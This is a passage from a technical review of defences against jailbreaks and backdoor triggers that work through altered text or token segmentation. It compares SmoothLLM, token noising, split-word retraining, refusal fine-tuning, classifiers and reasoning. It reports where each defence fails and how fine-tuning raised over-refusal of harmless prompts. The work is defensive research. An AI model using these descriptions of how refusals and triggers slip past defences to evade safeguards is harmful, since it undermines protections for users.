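The numbers in the last column add up only if every request that the model answered from the start counts as a successful attack, whereas a judge assessed the undefended answers. The rates with and without SmoothLLM therefore use different standards, and comparing them gives little evidence about the defence. The rate with SmoothLLM is higher in four of the five models. For Qwen-2.5, it is 20.5%, compared with 8.0% undefended, but requests answered from the start account for 16 of the 20.5 points.

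The benefit is clearest for Llama. Without a defence, attacks succeeded on 74 of the 200 requests (37%). Llama would have answered at most 20 of these without an attack, so attacks succeeded on at least 54 of the 180 requests it otherwise refused (30%). With SmoothLLM, attacks succeeded on 5.6% of those 180.

On 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, SmoothLLM also lowered the refusal rate in four of the five models, for example from 8.0% to 4.0% in Qwen-3-4B. Li and colleagues suggest that the majority vote overrides occasional mistaken refusals. But the noise may also weaken refusals in general. In a smaller test on 50 requests, Llama refused a majority of the noisy copies for 88% of the requests, while Qwen-2.5 did so for only 50%. Qwen-2.5 refused 84% of the 200 original requests.

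The tests of SmoothLLM didn't include backdoors. By a rough calculation, when 10% of the characters change, a six-letter trigger stays intact in 53% of copies, which gives about a 46% chance that most of the ten copies still contain it. A 30-character phrase would stay intact in only 4% of copies. At this setting, SmoothLLM might therefore stop a long exact phrase but miss a short one. It also runs the model at least ten times for each prompt.

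### Adding noise only to suspicious tokens

Changing only the likely trigger would do less damage. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, do this for text classifiers such as BERT, using the model's own reaction to find the suspicious token. Their method gives each token *t* the score

$$\text{score}(t)=\bigl(A(t)-\bar A\bigr)\,\frac{G(t)}{\bar G}.$$

*A*(*t*) is the total attention that *t* receives, averaged over all layers and attention heads. *G*(*t*) measures how strongly a small change in the token's embedding would affect the predicted class. Bars denote averages over the text. Each token distributes one unit of attention, so the average received is always 1. A token that receives 4 units and has five times the average *G* scores 15.

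The defender first scores a set of clean texts and sets a threshold that 95% of them stay below. When a new text scores above the threshold, the software inserts or replaces one or two characters in the highest-scoring token and classifies the altered text. This edit normally turns a rare string such as "cf" into different tokens. The defence needs no retraining, and processing one test set took 44 to 50 seconds, while fine-tuning on clean data took over 1,000 seconds.

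On BERT, the activation rate fell to zero for all three attacks across all three datasets. Das and colleagues also tested multi-word triggers on film reviews.

| Trigger | Activation rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the silver quill | 100% | 1.2% | 91.8% | 90.9% |
| a crimson echo | 100% | 5.8% | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| james bond | 83% | 2.2% | 92.4% | 91.4% |

In their examples, one word stood out in each phrase ("quill", "crimson" and "bond"), so altering that word was enough. This is further evidence that a model can learn one conspicuous part of a longer trigger. This pattern may not hold in general, because "James" and "Bond" had about equal effects in the Llama model of Sivapiromrat and colleagues.

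The method did worse on some other classifiers. With DeBERTa, one attack on news articles still succeeded 48.5% of the time. For ALBERT, Das and colleagues had to lower the threshold so far that about 35% of clean texts would exceed it. Against one attack on ALBERT, the activation rate was still 20.1% and accuracy was 81.5%, roughly ten points lower than with the other defences.

Only someone with the model's weights can compute the score, and a chat model has no single predicted class to calculate it from. The defence could also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because the most influential token in such a request may well be the dangerous word itself. Garbling such words had this effect on several of the models Li and colleagues tested. Das and colleagues tested only sentiment and topic classification, where this problem doesn't arise.

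### Retraining a classifier on split words

The defender can train the model to depend less on the trigger instead of changing every input. *MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025) does this with a small set of clean, labelled texts and doesn't need the model's original weights.

Their method first makes three altered copies of each text. In each copy, it splits at least ten words, or 30% of the words in longer texts, at a random point, so "funny" may become "fu nny". Each copy keeps the text's correct label. The researchers call this token splitting, but their example shows a space at each cut, so the method changes the text as well as the token ids.

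The backdoored model then trains on these copies. This weakens the backdoor but doesn't remove it. In the last stage, the retrained model serves as a teacher for the original backdoored one. The student learns to match the teacher's attention patterns and internal states while still giving the correct labels:

$$L=L_{\text{attention}}+\alpha L_{\text{labels}}+\beta L_{\text{states}}.$$

The constants α and β balance the three aims. Matching only the labels left activation rates of 47% to 54% on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, so the other two aims matter too.

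The table gives activation rates for BERT on SST-2, with a fifth of the clean training data. Layer poisoning attacks the model's lower layers.

| Attack | No defence | Ordinary clean fine-tuning | Training on split words | Full method | Accuracy before → after full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poisoned examples | 89.9% | 65.0% | 33.4% | 9.7% | 91.3% → 90.2% |
| layer poisoning | 94.4% | 93.4% | 26.0% | 15.9% | 90.7% → 90.7% |
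| embedding poisoning | 95.2% | 93.8% | 38.4% | 12.8% | 91.2% → 89.1% |

On a second collection, of longer film reviews, the full method left activation rates of 10% to 17%. Some of these activations are probably ordinary classification errors. A classifier with 90% accuracy mislabels about one text in ten even without a backdoor, and some of those errors fall into the class the attacker wanted.

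Ding and colleagues think splitting works because it produces texts unlike the training data, which forces the model to learn more general features. They compared it with other ways of altering text, and splitting was much better against two of the three attacks. Against the third, ordinary poisoned examples, randomly replacing, moving and deleting whole words worked better, leaving 27.2% compared with 33.4% for splitting. Their conclusion that splitting is best against all three attacks therefore does not match their figures.

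Part of the effect could instead come from random cuts that produce a trigger by accident. Attacks on BERT commonly use short strings such as "mn" and "mb" as triggers, and cutting words like "autumn" or "climb" can produce these. The model would then see the trigger with a correct label and unlearn the link directly. Inserting the similar string "cb", which wasn't a trigger, did almost nothing against layer or embedding poisoning. Repeating the experiment without the cuts that produce a trigger could separate the two explanations.

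The method may not carry over to chat models. The defender needs clean examples of the task with correct answers, which is realistic for film reviews but much harder for a model that answers any question. Ding and colleagues tested only single-word triggers on one small classifier with two labels. Training a chat model on split prompts might also affect its refusals, so the examples would have to include harmful requests with the right response.

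### Training refusals on altered requests

Li and colleagues trained chat models on altered harmful requests. They scored 68 combinations of model, training method and data, including 55 separately trained models. In the main version, half of the harmful training requests contained inserted spaces, digits in place of letters, scrambled letters or similar changes. They tested on 200 requests that were not in the training data, with up to 200 altered versions of each.

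They compared two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a request and trains it to imitate a refusal. Direct preference optimisation shows it a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, and makes the refusal more likely relative to the answer. The table compares the two at one training set size, with equal amounts of harmful and harmless data. The last three columns give the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model refused.

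| Model | Attacks, original model | Attacks, preference | Attacks, supervised | Safe prompts refused, original | Refused, preference | Refused, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 35.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
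| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 18.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 66.8% |

Preference training did not reliably protect the models, though it hardly changed how often they refused safe prompts. Mistral seemed to improve, so the researchers trained it four more times on a smaller set, changing only the random seed between runs. Attacks then succeeded on 20%, 22%, 25% and 37% of requests. The average is below the original 35%, but a developer who trains only one model may not get that improvement. More data didn't help Llama or Qwen-2.5. For the other two models, the researchers had too few preference pairs to draw a conclusion.

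The researchers report that supervised training closed the gap in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The claim is weak for Mistral because its rate fell by only 4.5 points, while different judges of the same answers disagreed by up to 18 points. The drop was large in Llama and Gemma, but both models then refused two-thirds of the safe prompts.

To test whether the training had repaired the intended weakness, Li and colleagues also applied their search for damaging spaces to safe prompts. If the model had learned specifically to recognise broken-up harmful words, refusals of harmful requests should become harder to reverse by adding spaces, while mistaken refusals of safe prompts should stay as easy to reverse. In Llama, the share of refusals reversed fell from 65% to 10% for harmful requests and from 68% to zero for safe prompts. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern, with refusals becoming harder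 to reverse whether the prompt was harmful or safe.

In a control experiment, Llama received the same training with unaltered requests. The share of harmful requests for which spaces could reverse the refusal fell by 49 percentage points, compared with 55 with altered requests. This control model also refused 67.6% of safe prompts. Most of the change may therefore come from training on many refusals rather than from showing the model broken-up words.

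Qwen-3-4B came closest to a selective repair. Spaces reversed about as many of its refusals of safe prompts as before, but fewer of its refusals of harmful requests. However, attacks had succeeded on only 8.5% of requests at first, and the fall to 7.5% is too small to count as evidence. All these models were fine-tuned by adjusting few parameters, so heavier training might do better.

An earlier pilot shows how much the choice of training answers matters. The researchers trained models on the preferred answers in a public safety dataset, which are often just the less harmful of two answers rather than refusals. The models refused only 8% to 17% of harmful requests, even though spaces reversed the logit gap less often than before. An improvement in that measure therefore doesn't by itself make a model safer.

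Adding a separate classifier worked better in the same tests. With Llama Guard 3 in front of the model, attack success fell from 37% to 10% for Llama and from 35% to 7% for Mistral, while refusals of safe prompts rose by less than one percentage point. Adding a safety reminder to Llama's system message lowered attack success to 11% but raised refusals of safe prompts to 25.6%. Using a classifier means running a second model. Alternative segmentations can also cause it to misclassify prompts, so a service that accepts token ids should re-encode them before passing them to the classifier.

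### Reasoning, and training on varied segmentations

Letting the model reason before it answers leaves the tokens unchanged. With reasoning, attack success in Qwen-3-4B fell from 5.5% to 1.5%, or from 11 successes to 3, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. Li and colleagues also examined 154 of the reasoning texts and found that 99% of the refusals among them were based on explicit safety reasoning.

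Reasoning makes every answer slower and uses more computation, and Llama's results showed that not every model benefits. The experiment tested only altered requests, so it does not show that reasoning would stop a planted trigger. A backdoor could affect the reasoning as well as the answer.

Training on varied segmentations would address the problem earlier. StochasTok, which Anya Sims and colleagues proposed in 2025, randomly splits some tokens into smaller ones during training so that a model learns how its tokens are spelt. Sun and colleagues group it with BPE-dropout as a response to standard BPE always splitting a text the same way. StochasTok is meant to improve a model's understanding of words, not its safety, and a model could become better at reading re-split requests without becoming better at refusing them.

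Extending refusals as well would require safety examples with varied segmentations. Geh and colleagues suggest that a full solution may even require safety training during pre-training. The altered requests in Li and colleagues' experiments don't test either idea, because they change the text itself, and the model receives the new text in its canonical segmentation.

Training on varied segmentations could also make a backdoor more robust. If the training data contain poisoned examples, random splitting would show the model the trigger in many forms, and it might learn to react to all of them. This would help a developer who wants a control phrase to keep working, but it is also a reason to check data from unknown sources before adding the variation.

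### Choosing a defence

None of these measures protects against a changed tokeniser. For that, the operator has to compare the tokeniser's files with the originals. The table lists the other threats. Where a defence has not been tested directly, its known failure is inferred from how it works.

| Defence | Threat it answers | Main cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept only text, or re-encode ids | same text sent as other ids | users lose control over ids | edited text and typed triggers get through |
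| undo digits and capitals | edited text | can damage names, numbers and code | inserted spaces |
| remove rarely used tokens | misspellings that produce under-trained tokens | can break deliberate triggers | triggers made of other tokens |
| split the input at random | triggers that depend on exact ids | poorer understanding | one-character triggers; can weaken refusals |
| SmoothLLM | edited harmful requests | at least ten runs per checked prompt | noise can turn a refusal into an answer |
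| noise on suspicious tokens | short triggers in classifiers | needs the model's weights | weak on some classifiers; untested on chat models |
| retrain on split words | one-word triggers in classifiers | clean labelled data and two rounds of training | untested on longer triggers and chat models |
| preference training on altered requests | edited harmful requests | training and preference data | results vary between runs |
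| supervised training on altered requests | edited harmful requests | many refusals of harmless prompts | little effect in Mistral and both Qwen models |
| separate classifier | edited harmful requests | a second model | alternative segmentations, unless the service re-encodes ids |
| reasoning before the answer | edited harmful requests | slower answers | no benefit in Llama |
| train on varied segmentations | same text sent as other ids | changes to training | untested for refusals; could strengthen a backdoor |
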